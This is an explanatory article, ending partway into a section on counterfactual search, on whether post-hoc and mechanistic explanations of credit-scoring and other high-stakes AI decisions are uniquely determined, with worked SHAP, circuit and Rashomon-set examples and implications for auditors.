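# Identifiability of explanations for high-stakes AI decisions, and what it means for auditing

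## What it means for an explanation to be the only one

An explanation of an AI decision is identifiable if, for a fixed behaviour and a fixed set of standards, only one explanation meets the standards. The term comes from statistics and econometrics, where researchers ask whether data could determine an unknown quantity before they ask how best to estimate it. Identifiability matters for machine learning because banks, hospitals, courts and employers now act on the output of models too complex for anyone to read, and often justify their decisions with explanations that software computes afterwards. If several contradictory explanations meet the same standards, anyone who reports one of them as the reason for a decision is claiming more than the evidence supports.

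*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant, Alice, who is refused a loan because a credit-risk model rates her a bad risk with high confidence. Alice wants to know what to change before she applies again. A reviewer at the bank, who can overturn the refusal, wants to know whether the model relied on anything sensible. An outside auditor wants to know how the system reaches its decisions in general and whether it applies the same criteria to everyone.

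An auditor may not be able to judge a model by its outcomes alone. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for the group they belong to. Both are approved, but the model gives more weight to one applicant's debt and to the other's income. The approval rates look fair, and only an account of how the model weighs its inputs would reveal the difference.

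If paying off a credit card would get Alice the loan, it does her no harm that asking for a smaller loan would also have worked. But an explanation on file is useful to an auditor only if a second analyst using the same system and tool would have filed a compatible one. As Mahale (2026) writes in *Explanation Multiplicity*, "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion."

### The kinds of explanation

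Alice will usually receive a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the fact for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. The most familiar kind is a feature attribution, a list of numbers for how much each input contributed to one output. SHAP, the best-known method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It adds a feature to every possible group of the other features, records how much the model's output changes each time, and takes a weighted average.

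A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as requesting a loan of €5,000 instead of €8,000. There are usually many such changes, and the provider chooses which to show. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that a provider can rerun a randomised generator and suppress the results it dislikes, and that an auditor who sees only the reported explanations can rarely check whether this has happened. A written reason is a sentence or paragraph in ordinary language, written by a staff member or a language model.

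A mechanistic explanation describes which algorithm a network runs and where in the network it runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) give the example of a vision network that recognises rectangles. Some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part checks that there are four right angles. A circuit is the part of a network's computational graph (its components and their connections) that, according to the explanation, produces a given behaviour.

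Researchers test circuits by interfering with their components and observing what changes. In ablation they switch a component off, and in patching they overwrite its value with the one it took on a different input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, links ablation to whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and patching to whether it is sufficient. But as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, an ablation that changes the output establishes only the effect of that edit on the inputs tested. Another component might have passed the same test.

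### Identification in statistics

Later work on explanations borrowed its definition of identifiability from Rothenberg (1971), *Identification in Parametric Models*. Rothenberg defines a structure as a set of hypotheses that implies a single probability distribution for the data. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution, and a structure is identifiable if no other admissible structure is equivalent to it.

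Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give an example in which an analyst wants to know the slope relating an outcome to a quantity that can be recorded only with error. In the first case, the true quantity has variance 2, the recording error has variance 2, the slope is 1, and the leftover variation in the outcome is 3. The recorded quantity then has variance 2 + 2 = 4, the outcome has variance 1² × 2 + 3 = 5, and the covariance between them is 1 × 2 = 2. In the second case, the true quantity has variance 1, the recording error has variance 3, the slope is 2, and the leftover variation is 1. The variances and covariance are the same as before, at 1 + 3 = 4, 2² × 1 + 1 = 5 and 2 × 1 = 2. Because the data follow a normal distribution with mean zero, these three numbers describe the distribution completely, and even a billion observations could not distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope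 of 2.

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, had already explained why by splitting inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the distribution that produced them, and the second from that distribution to the equations that describe behaviour. A larger sample helps only with the first step. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, turns this into a test. An unknown is identified if, given the model and everything that unlimited data of the available type could reveal, only one value of it remains possible. Lewbel insists that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment. In the slope example, an analyst who knew the size of the recording error would have the answer.

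### From parameters to explanations

Méloux and colleagues applied the definition to explanations of neural networks, replacing structures with candidate explanations and fit to the data with standards of validity, such as "the circuit reproduces the network's output on every test input". An explanation is identifiable if it alone meets the standards for the behaviour in question. When they counted every explanation of some very small networks, they almost never found just one.

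*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states the same idea as a minimisation problem. (The title recalls a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The analyst fixes three things: a distribution over questions to put to the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The score of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E_q [ D( q(C), S_e(q) ) ],

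where q(C) is the answer that the network C really gives to question q, S_e(q) is the answer that e predicts, and D is the distance between them, averaged over the questions. The explanation is identifiable if a single e has the lowest score, apart from differences that the analyst agreed beforehand to ignore.

The paper's worked example can be adapted to a credit system. Let X be 1 if an applicant has missed a payment. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the system refuses the loan if either of them is 1. The usual test of whether a circuit explains the refusals is to switch off everything outside it and compare outputs. With B off, A alone still yields a refusal for exactly those applicants who missed a payment. B alone does the same with A off, and so do A and B together, so all three circuits have an error of zero. A preference for smaller circuits rules out the pair but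 leaves A and B tied, and because they play identical roles, no even-handed preference can break the tie.

Setting A or B directly does distinguish between the explanations. If A is forced to 1 for an applicant with a clean record, the system refuses the application. "B alone" predicts an approval, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both. A bank that believed "A alone" and removed A to stop penalising missed payments would have changed nothing, because B would still trigger refusals.

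### When two explanations conflict

Two explanations can differ without conflicting. They are incompatible if they share the same goal and level of detail but posit different mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues identify two such cases: different algorithms for the same behaviour, and the same algorithm in different places in the network. The second case matters to anyone who plans to repair the system by editing the part named in the explanation.

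The condition about detail is there because accounts at different levels can all be true at once. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the vision scientist David Marr's three levels: what a computation is for, which algorithm carries it out, and how a physical machine implements the algorithm. "The system screens out likely defaulters", "it refuses when debt exceeds a set share of income" and a list of matrix multiplications could all describe Alice's refusal correctly. But "it refuses when debt exceeds a set share of income" and "it refuses when savings fall below a set amount" are accounts of the same decisions at the same level, so at most one can be right about the algorithm.

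Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of its internal computations, and that other explanations are good to the extent that they match it step by step. But a unique mechanism may well exist and still not be identifiable from the available evidence, as in the credit example, where the true circuit was always the pair. Other researchers argue that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the system. That standard is fair for many engineering purposes but poor for an auditor who has to certify how a system reaches its decisions, because two explanations can predict the same refusals and give different accounts of how the system reached them.

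### What observation alone cannot settle

There is a short general argument for why watching a system, however long, may leave its mechanism open. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, let O stand for everything on record and Z for a hidden attribute or mechanism. The records have a distribution p(o). A proposed account of what lies behind them is a conditional distribution q(z|o), the probability of each mechanism given each record. Together they give

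p_q(o,z) = p(o) q(z|o).

Summing this over all values of z gives p(o) for any choice of q, because the conditional probabilities for each record sum to 1. Every account therefore has the same observed part.

Suppose that 2% of a bank's files show high debt, a certain postcode and a refusal, and that either a debt rule or a postcode rule produced each of these refusals. One account attributes 90% of them to the debt rule (1.8% of all files) and 10% to the postcode rule (0.2%). Another account reverses those shares. A million more files would measure the 2% more precisely but would not show which account is right, because both add up to the same 2%. Joshi and colleagues give the simpler example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never tell them apart, but a magnet will do so immediately.

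The argument puts no restriction on q, though analysts usually have some, and it does not establish whether any particular explanation has a serious rival. It does show that accuracy on the record cannot count in favour of one mechanism over another. An institution that names a mechanism therefore needs either an assumption that excludes the alternatives or a new kind of evidence.

An AI auditor is also better placed than most people who study hidden causes, because a model's owner can open it for inspection. Popoola and Sheppard describe the barrier as permanent for methods that use only inputs and outputs. Access to a model's internals helps but does not guarantee a single explanation. In the credit example, both components were visible and the standard test still could not distinguish between them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports alternative neuron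 groups in pre-trained language models from three families, so competing explanations are not limited to toy models.

Part of an explanation may be identifiable even when the whole is not. In the formulation of Dufour and Hsiao (2006), a function of the unknowns is identifiable if it takes the same value in every observationally equivalent structure. If Alice's postcode plays no part in any explanation of her refusal that still fits the evidence, the auditor can report that, even if the circuit is still in dispute. Evidence that narrows the answer to a set of possibilities gives partial identification.

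### Faithful, stable, accurate

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and a high score does not prove that the explanation is the only one. Lin and Liu (2026) put this as "Validation is not identification" in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They recall an experiment in which researchers patched the direction in a network's internal state that seemed to carry a feature, and got the change in behaviour they expected. Activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect. To conclude that a successful patch has identified the mechanism, an analyst has to assume that the patched parts account for every causal path, that the patch did not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the chosen metric captures the property of interest. Lin and Liu find that papers seldom state these assumptions.

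Stability, meaning that a rerun gives the same answer, can fail even when identifiability holds. Once an analyst has settled how SHAP should treat missing features, exactly one set of attributions is correct. Computing it exactly requires evaluating 2^(d−1) groups of features for each of d features. The data behind Alice's case has sixteen features, which makes 32,768 groups per feature, so software estimates the attributions from samples. One run put credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration at the top of Alice's list. Another run on the same model and application put savings, checking account status and credit history there. Stability is even easier to achieve without identifiability. A program that always starts from the same random seed will return circuit A every time, even though circuit B is exactly as good.

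A model's forecast can be identifiable even when the explanation for it is not, so accuracy is little evidence of the reasons behind a forecast. Mukundan and colleagues discuss a hiring model that accurately predicts how long employees stay. An employer who reads a low forecast as a lack of diligence goes beyond the evidence, because people also leave over working conditions or better offers elsewhere.

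An identifiable explanation can still be false. If the analyst of the credit system had listed only "A alone" and "no circuit" as candidates, "A alone" would have been the only candidate with zero error, and it would have been wrong. In econometrics, *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* (Hendry, Lu and Mizon, 2001) treats uniqueness and correspondence to reality as separate aspects of identification.

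### Where rival explanations come from

Alice's two lists differ because of computing noise. The target is well defined, but the software's estimate of it is off by a different amount on each run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies this as estimation error, which ordinary statistics can address by taking more samples, repeating runs, and reporting the spread instead of a single result.

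Explanations can also differ because the definition leaves some choices open. SHAP, for example, has to fill in the features it leaves out, and it takes the values from a background set of other people. Comparing Alice with all past applicants is a different question from comparing her with approved applicants only, so both sets of attributions can be correct, and more computing won't make them agree. Hwang and colleagues show how easily an analyst can confuse this with noise. Summarising the background by a few clusters made reruns agree better, but it also changed the question, and the resulting explanations could diverge sharply from those that used the full training data. It helps if somebody chooses a definition, defends it as the right one for the purpose, and publishes it so that others can repeat the calculation.

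The remaining cause is true underdetermination, where the calculation is exact, everyone agrees on the definitions, and the evidence still fits incompatible explanations equally well. An analyst can either narrow the set of admissible explanations, which works only as well as the reasons for narrowing it, or test the system in new ways, such as forcing A to 1. It was obvious which intervention to try in the credit example, but in a large network, where backup pathways may become active only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations.

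Mistaking one cause for another wastes effort and can mislead. Suppose a system uses both circuit A and circuit B, and a search program returns each on half its runs. An auditor who treats this variation as noise and averages ten thousand runs will get a very precise figure of 50%, but won't learn that the system uses both circuits.

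## Feature attributions for a single decision

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a total among the members of a team. Defenders of SHAP often cite a theorem that no other rule has the same short list of attractive properties. The theorem does not guarantee identifiability, because it takes as given what each group of members would achieve without the others. To apply the rule to a model's inputs, somebody has to decide what it means for an input to be missing.

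### Computing a Shapley value

Take a bank that scores applicants with the formula

score = 0.5 × income + 1 × years employed,

with income in thousands of euros. One applicant earns 30 and has worked for 2 years, for a score of 17. The average past applicant earns 40 and has worked for 4 years, for a score of 24. The attributions have to account for the shortfall of 7.

A coalition is any subset of the inputs. The value function v gives each coalition a number, which stands for the score the model would produce if it knew only those inputs. The formula can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap from the background set. SHAP usually averages the model's output over many background people, but for a linear model it makes no difference if the average person stands in for all of them. Two inputs make four coalitions:

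| Inputs taken from the applicant | Score, rest filled from (40, 4) | Score, rest filled from (34, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 26 |
| income | 19 | 24 |
| years employed | 22 | 19 |
| both | 17 | 17 |

Using the middle column, add the applicant's inputs one at a time. If income enters first, the score goes from 24 to 19, a change of −5. If income enters after years employed, the score goes from 22 to 17, which is −5 again. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so income gets −5. The same steps give −2 for years employed, and the two attributions add up to the shortfall. With n inputs, averaging over every order of entry comes to

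φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

Here N is the set of all inputs, S runs over the subsets of N that leave out input i, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The order made no difference above because the model adds its inputs, but it matters when inputs interact. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the example of a model that adds two inputs and cubes the sum. The background value is 0 for both inputs, and the applicant's values are 5 and 1. If the larger input enters first, it raises the output from 0 to 125. If it enters second, it raises the output from 1 to 216, an increase of 215. Nothing in the model favours either order, so the Shapley value weights them equally. It attributes 170 to the larger input, the average of 125 and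 215, and the remaining 46 to the other.

### The comparison group can change the reason

Suppose the bank compares the applicant with people it approved, who earn 34 on average and have worked for 9 years. The last column of the table now gives −2 for income and −7 for years employed, so the main reason for the low score changes from low income to a short employment history. The model is linear and the attributions are calculated exactly, without random sampling, so this change comes only from the choice of comparison group.

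*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives the attribution for input j in a linear model as w_j (x_j − E[X_j]), the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Any change in that average therefore directly changes the attribution. As with Alice, the attributions computed from two different averages are correct answers to different questions.

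Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same reversal in a simulation of credit-bureau records. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. Compared with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most. This is to be expected, because choosing comparators that share the applicant's worst feature leaves little difference for that feature to explain. US rules on refusal notices describe comparisons both with applicants at or just above the passing score and with all applicants, so lenders have some choice of comparison group.

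Sundararajan and Najmi see an advantage in this freedom. If the background matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age, those inputs get an attribution of zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. That would suit Alice, but it would mislead an auditor looking for age discrimination, because age would get an attribution of zero even if the model relied heavily on it.

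Besides the background, the value function depends on how missing inputs are filled in. Filling them in independently of the known ones can create people who don't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The conditional version of SHAP avoids this by averaging the model's output over people who share the applicant's known inputs, but then inputs the model doesn't use can receive credit. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model squares an input y and ignores an input x. Almost everyone has x = 1 and a y of 1 or 2, but one person has x = 5 and y = 5. Knowing that x is 5 identifies that person, so x gets half the credit, 11.25 out of 22.5. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, and the conditional method gave all seven non-zero attributions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley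 value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar case in which an input with a weight of zero gets as much credit as the correlated input that the model uses.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor checking whether the model uses an applicant's ethnicity directly needs a method that assigns zero to inputs the model doesn't use. The conditional attributions may be more useful for checking whether the scores carry information about ethnicity through other inputs.

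Analysts must also choose which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared explanations of a single model's probability of default, its log-odds (the logarithm of that probability divided by the probability of repayment) and its final yes-or-no decision. The most important feature and the sign of an attribution could both differ between these outputs. This happens because averaging outputs and then changing the scale gives a different result from changing the scale first. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, two equally likely records have log-odds of 0 and 4, which average 2. Averaging their probabilities and converting the result to log-odds gives 1.05.

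Some of these choices matter little. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, held a classifier fixed and replaced exact age with age bands. SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its run-to-run noise in all six conditions, with median ratios of change to noise between 2.4 and 59. But the top three features typically stayed the same, and the median rank correlation was above 0.979. If the bank tells customers only their top three reasons, using age bands would rarely change those reasons, but the choice of comparison group might.

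With a published value function, two analysts who compute exactly will get the same numbers, so Sundararajan and Najmi go a little too far when they conclude that the many versions make the uniqueness theorem meaningless for explaining models. But the theorem doesn't determine the value function, and they try to settle that choice with extra conditions. For example, if the output never falls when an input rises, then raising the input should never lower its attribution. Only the method that fills in missing inputs from a single background person meets this condition and a few others. But if analysts instead require attributions to be proportional to the inputs whenever the model depends only on their sum, they get Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the background to the applicant. In the cubing example, it gives 180 and 36, where the Shapley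 value gave 170 and 46. Anyone who wants a unique answer still has to justify choosing one condition over the other.

### What an exact attribution leaves open

A customer who reads "income: −5" will probably conclude that a higher income would raise the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this inference is unreliable for a large class of models, even if the background is fixed and the calculation is exact.

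Their theorem covers every method with two properties, and both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have them. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output over the background:

Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)].

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

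The problem appears even in a model with one input, income. Suppose the background is a single person with an income of €40,000 and a score of 20, and the applicant has an income of €30,000 and a score of 15. By completeness, the attribution to income must be 15 − 20 = −5, whatever the model does at other incomes. Between €28,000 and €32,000, the score rises by one point per thousand euros under model A and falls by one point per thousand under model B. Both models then climb to a score of 20 at €40,000. They give the applicant the same attribution of −5, but a raise from €30,000 to €32,000 would increase the score from 15 to 17 under model A and reduce it from 15 to 13 under model B.

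Conversely, two models can behave identically near an applicant's income and still produce different attributions. Suppose model C matches model A exactly between 28 and 32 but falls to 10 at an income of 40. The attribution is now 15 − 10 = +5, although a small raise would have the same effect under A and C.

To state the general result, Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the applicant, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". The user may apply any rule to the attributions, including a rule with some randomness in it. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem is

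specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and always rejecting achieves 0 and 1. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off than these.

The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously around the applicant and that some background people lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine either hypothesised behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks can. The proof generalises the income example. One chooses either behaviour near the applicant, then adjusts the slope of a line outside the neighbourhood until the background average takes the value that completeness requires. Linearity lets one repeat this for each input separately.

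The theorem therefore doesn't cover linear models. In the bank's formula, dividing the attribution of −5 by the applicant's distance from the average, 30 − 40 = −10, recovers the weight of 0.5. For very small changes, the gradient (the model's slope at the applicant) gives the right answer, while SHAP may not. An input with only two values, such as whether the applicant has a guarantor, has no meaningful neighbourhood, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. They expect a similar result for the conditional version of SHAP but don't prove it.

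Bilodeau and colleagues also found the problem in models less contrived than B, including trained networks. For the simple curves axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they show that under mild conditions on the background, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them on credit approval, and took 20 test cases from each. For each case they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs near the applicant) did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

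The experiments are weaker evidence against SHAP than they look, at least for deciding which way to move a feature. They relied on reading a high positive attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. That reading fails even for the bank's linear formula, where income has an attribution of −5 although more income helps. A reader who also checked whether the applicant's value was above or below the background would do better, at least when the model is close to linear. The experiments are therefore better evidence against this common reading than for the claim that attributions of trained models contain no information. The theorem does rule out a guarantee, but the user can avoid the problem by running the model with an income of 32 and looking at the score.

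### Running the same explanation twice

The discussion so far assumed exact computation. Hwang and colleagues measured how much sampling changes the explanations. They used one random seed for training the model and another for drawing the background people. Changing only the background seed shows how much a single model's explanations move, and changing only the training seed shows the effect of retraining. The separation isn't perfect, because the software also samples coalitions, which the background seed doesn't fully control.

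The experiments applied this design to four datasets. German Credit has 988 loan applicants and Diabetes has 392 patients. ACS Income, which covers earnings in Virginia, and Give Me Some Credit, which covers serious late payment, have about 45,000 people each. The models ranged from single decision trees to neural networks. Each explanation used 100 background people, a common setting in SHAP tutorials. Five runs per person gave ten pairs of explanations to compare. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones.

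Whether two runs appear to agree depends heavily on the measure. The ordinary distance between two lists of attributions barely changes when two features with nearly equal attributions swap ranks, but the swap can change the reason a customer reads. Hwang and colleagues therefore also compared the top three features and the full rankings. To judge what counts as a large difference, they simulated random explanations. For distances, they randomly divided a fixed total attribution among the features. For rankings, they shuffled a shared order using the Mallows model, in which a reordering is less likely the more pairs of features it reverses.

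When difference was measured by distance, the share of pairs that differed by more than the random reference rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. The share was much higher for one of the neural networks, the FT-Transformer, when difference was measured by top-three membership. Its top three features differed in 24% of pairs on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. The random reference for this measure was so low that a single changed feature was enough to exceed it, so these figures are best read as how often the top three changed.

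On Give Me Some Credit, even the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, and the five runs did not all give the same leading feature for 67.7% of the people in that test. A more sophisticated way of choosing the background lowered these figures only to 32.0% and 62.0%. The leading feature differed much less often on the smaller datasets, in 4.4% of pairs on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes.

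Alice's refusal, which comes from German Credit, is an extreme case. Across her five runs, the number of existing credit lines ranked anywhere from second to eleventh, and no feature made the top three in four or more runs. The typical applicant in the same data had three features that made the top three that often. Only 0.2% of the sets of rankings simulated from the random reference disagreed as much as Alice's, while 68% disagreed as much as the median applicant's. A complete reversal can happen, but most applicants to her bank would get much the same top three each time.

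The model gave her a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk, so her case also shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations usually varied more for uncertain predictions (probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) than for confident ones (above 0.9 or below 0.1). On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, though, the feature rankings of several kinds of model varied more for confident predictions. A likely reason is that confidence depends on the total of the features' contributions, while the ranking depends on the gaps between them. If ten features each contribute a similar small amount, the total can be large enough for a confident prediction even though the order of the features is almost arbitrary.

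This noise comes from the computation, so more computing reduces it. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 background people instead of 100 cut the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using the full training set as background cut it to roughly zero. On German Credit, 9–13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks even with the full background, because the software sampled only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible coalitions of sixteen features. Explaining 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. That is slow for a whole portfolio, but a bank explaining a single loan refusal can easily do a few more runs.

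Summarising the background with clusters is unreliable. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the explanations based on clusters had different top three features from the explanation based on the full background, compared with 6% for plain random sampling.

### Disagreement between methods

An analyst who distrusts SHAP and tries another method will often get a different answer. This is usually called the disagreement problem, after Krishna and colleagues' *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they ran into it in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues tested six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people commonly treat as interchangeable.

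*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports similar results for a model of credit risk. It compares how SHAP and LIME rank seventeen features by their importance over many applicants. The methods share eight of their top ten features, but the order of those eight is only loosely related (a Kendall correlation of 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). With so few features, chance alone could produce a correlation that high. Home ownership ranks first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. A bank could therefore use either method to report much the same unordered list of important factors, but the principal reason it reported would depend on the method.

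*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if they compute the same quantity, with the same background and the same way of handling missing inputs. LIME estimates how the output changes near the applicant, while SHAP divides up the difference in output between the applicant and a background that may be far away. In the income example, a local method would report a positive slope for model A and a negative one for model B, while SHAP reports −5 for both. The slopes and the −5 measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, and a majority vote between them would be meaningless.

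Some of the disagreement is also noise. In Patel's experiment with age, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs, and in four of the six conditions the effect of the age bands was no larger than LIME's own variation. Before interpreting a disagreement, an analyst should rerun each method and check that they all explain the same output against the same background. Any remaining disagreement may come from the methods' definitions, in which case the analyst has to decide which quantity the audit needs.

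### Equally good models with different reasons

A bank usually has many possible models that predict about equally well, and it deploys one. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class F whose loss (its average error) is within a small tolerance ε of the best:

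R_ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }.

Suppose every past applicant had saved exactly half a year's income. The formulas "0.5 × income" and "1 × savings" then produce the same score for any given past applicant. For an applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 15, against averages of 40 and 20, the first formula attributes −5 to income and nothing to savings, while the second attributes −5 to savings and nothing to income. Data on a million more such applicants would not help us choose between the formulas, but data on a single applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 25 would, because the formulas give that applicant scores of 15 and 25.

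In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting this with model class reliance, which *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes as a measure of how much a feature's importance varies within a class of models. It applies partial identification to importance by giving the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in any model in the Rashomon set, instead of a single value. In the example, income's importance runs from zero to the full amount. If the lower end of the range is well above zero, every good model in the class relies on the feature, and the analyst can say so without knowing which model is in use.

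The ranges can be very wide in practice. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) measures a feature's importance by shuffling its values between people and seeing how much worse the model predicts. Across near-optimal decision trees, the scaled importance of two features that record prior convictions ranged from 0 (least important) to 1 (most important). Both features seem to come from the same count of convictions, so part of the range may reflect trees using one in place of the other. Even so, someone who looked at only one tree could have reported the same feature as the most important or the least important, depending on the tree.

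*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-optimal trees. The Kendall correlation was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a bank dataset, where the two rankings were slightly closer to opposite than to identical. The ranking from the best 100 trees was closer to that of the larger set, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.64. An analyst may therefore not need a very large set of models to see that the best one is unrepresentative.

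These results are about importance over a whole population. For single decisions, Thackshanaramana compared the SHAP rankings of pairs of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Rankings were usually similar for models of the same type, and the conflicts were concentrated between types, such as decision trees and linear models. Thackshanaramana gives the example of a defendant whom two models rate as high-risk. The main feature in the explanation is prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the logistic regression.

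The linear formula from earlier helps explain why. In a linear model, the attribution for one input can't depend on the value of another, as it can in a tree. If the real pattern involves an interaction, such as debt mattering more for people with short employment histories, the two types of model have to represent it differently. Thackshanaramana argues that this gap doesn't disappear with more data. But "the same predictions" is a weak condition here, because it only means that the models agree on yes or no for the cases in the data. SHAP also depends on their scores and on their outputs for the artificial mixtures of people it creates, where the models could differ a lot and nobody has checked.

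Attributions can also differ between models of the same type. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data, or which units the training procedure temporarily switched off. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, up to about half of the test images got different labels from at least two networks of similar accuracy. Even when two networks gave the same label, their attributions could differ considerably, particularly on tabular data when the starting weights varied. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer networks within the tolerance, but those networks disagreed more, so the number of good models was a poor guide to how much they disagreed. Apicella and colleagues add that different attributions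 are not conclusive proof of different internal mechanisms.

None of this by itself makes the explanation of Alice's refusal ambiguous, because one particular model refused her, and other models' reasons for refusing her wouldn't change what that model did. In the savings example, a bank that uses "0.5 × income" refused its applicant because of income, and an auditor who can inspect the model will see that. The other models matter when someone uses the explanation to support a broader claim. A bank might say that low savings make people default, when an equally accurate model ignores savings. It might retrain its model every quarter and keep last quarter's explanation on file. Or an auditor without access might build a substitute that reproduces the bank's decisions and explain that instead, but the explanation may describe only the substitute.

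A bank that does want its explanation to represent all good models could average their explanations. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of spread with any such average, for example how often each feature ranks first. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) raises the prior question of whether the explanations cluster around a single one. They don't in the savings example, where averaging the two formulas gives −2.5 to income and −2.5 to savings. That average describes neither model, and a standard deviation wouldn't show that every model uses exactly one of the two features.

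The bank could also train its model so that fewer alternatives remain. *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, by Srinivas, notes that two models can agree on infinitely many predictions and still have very different gradients, because ordinary training rewards only the outputs. Srinivas suggests training models to be as smooth as possible, which makes their gradients less arbitrary. In the income example, limiting how sharply the score may bend would rule out model B and leave something close to the straight line. But one smooth model can still rely on savings where another relies on income, so smoothness would not determine which one the bank gets.

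## Counterfactual and written explanations

Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual explanation with one query, so counterfactuals avoid the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues found in feature attributions. If the bank tells Alice that it would have lent her €5,000, an auditor can resubmit her application for that amount and see whether the model approves it. But many other counterfactuals for the same refusal would also pass this check.

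### Finding a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote that an ideal counterfactual changes the input as little as possible while still changing the outcome. For an applicant x and a model f, the software looks for the x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = approve,

where d is some measure of the distance between two applications.

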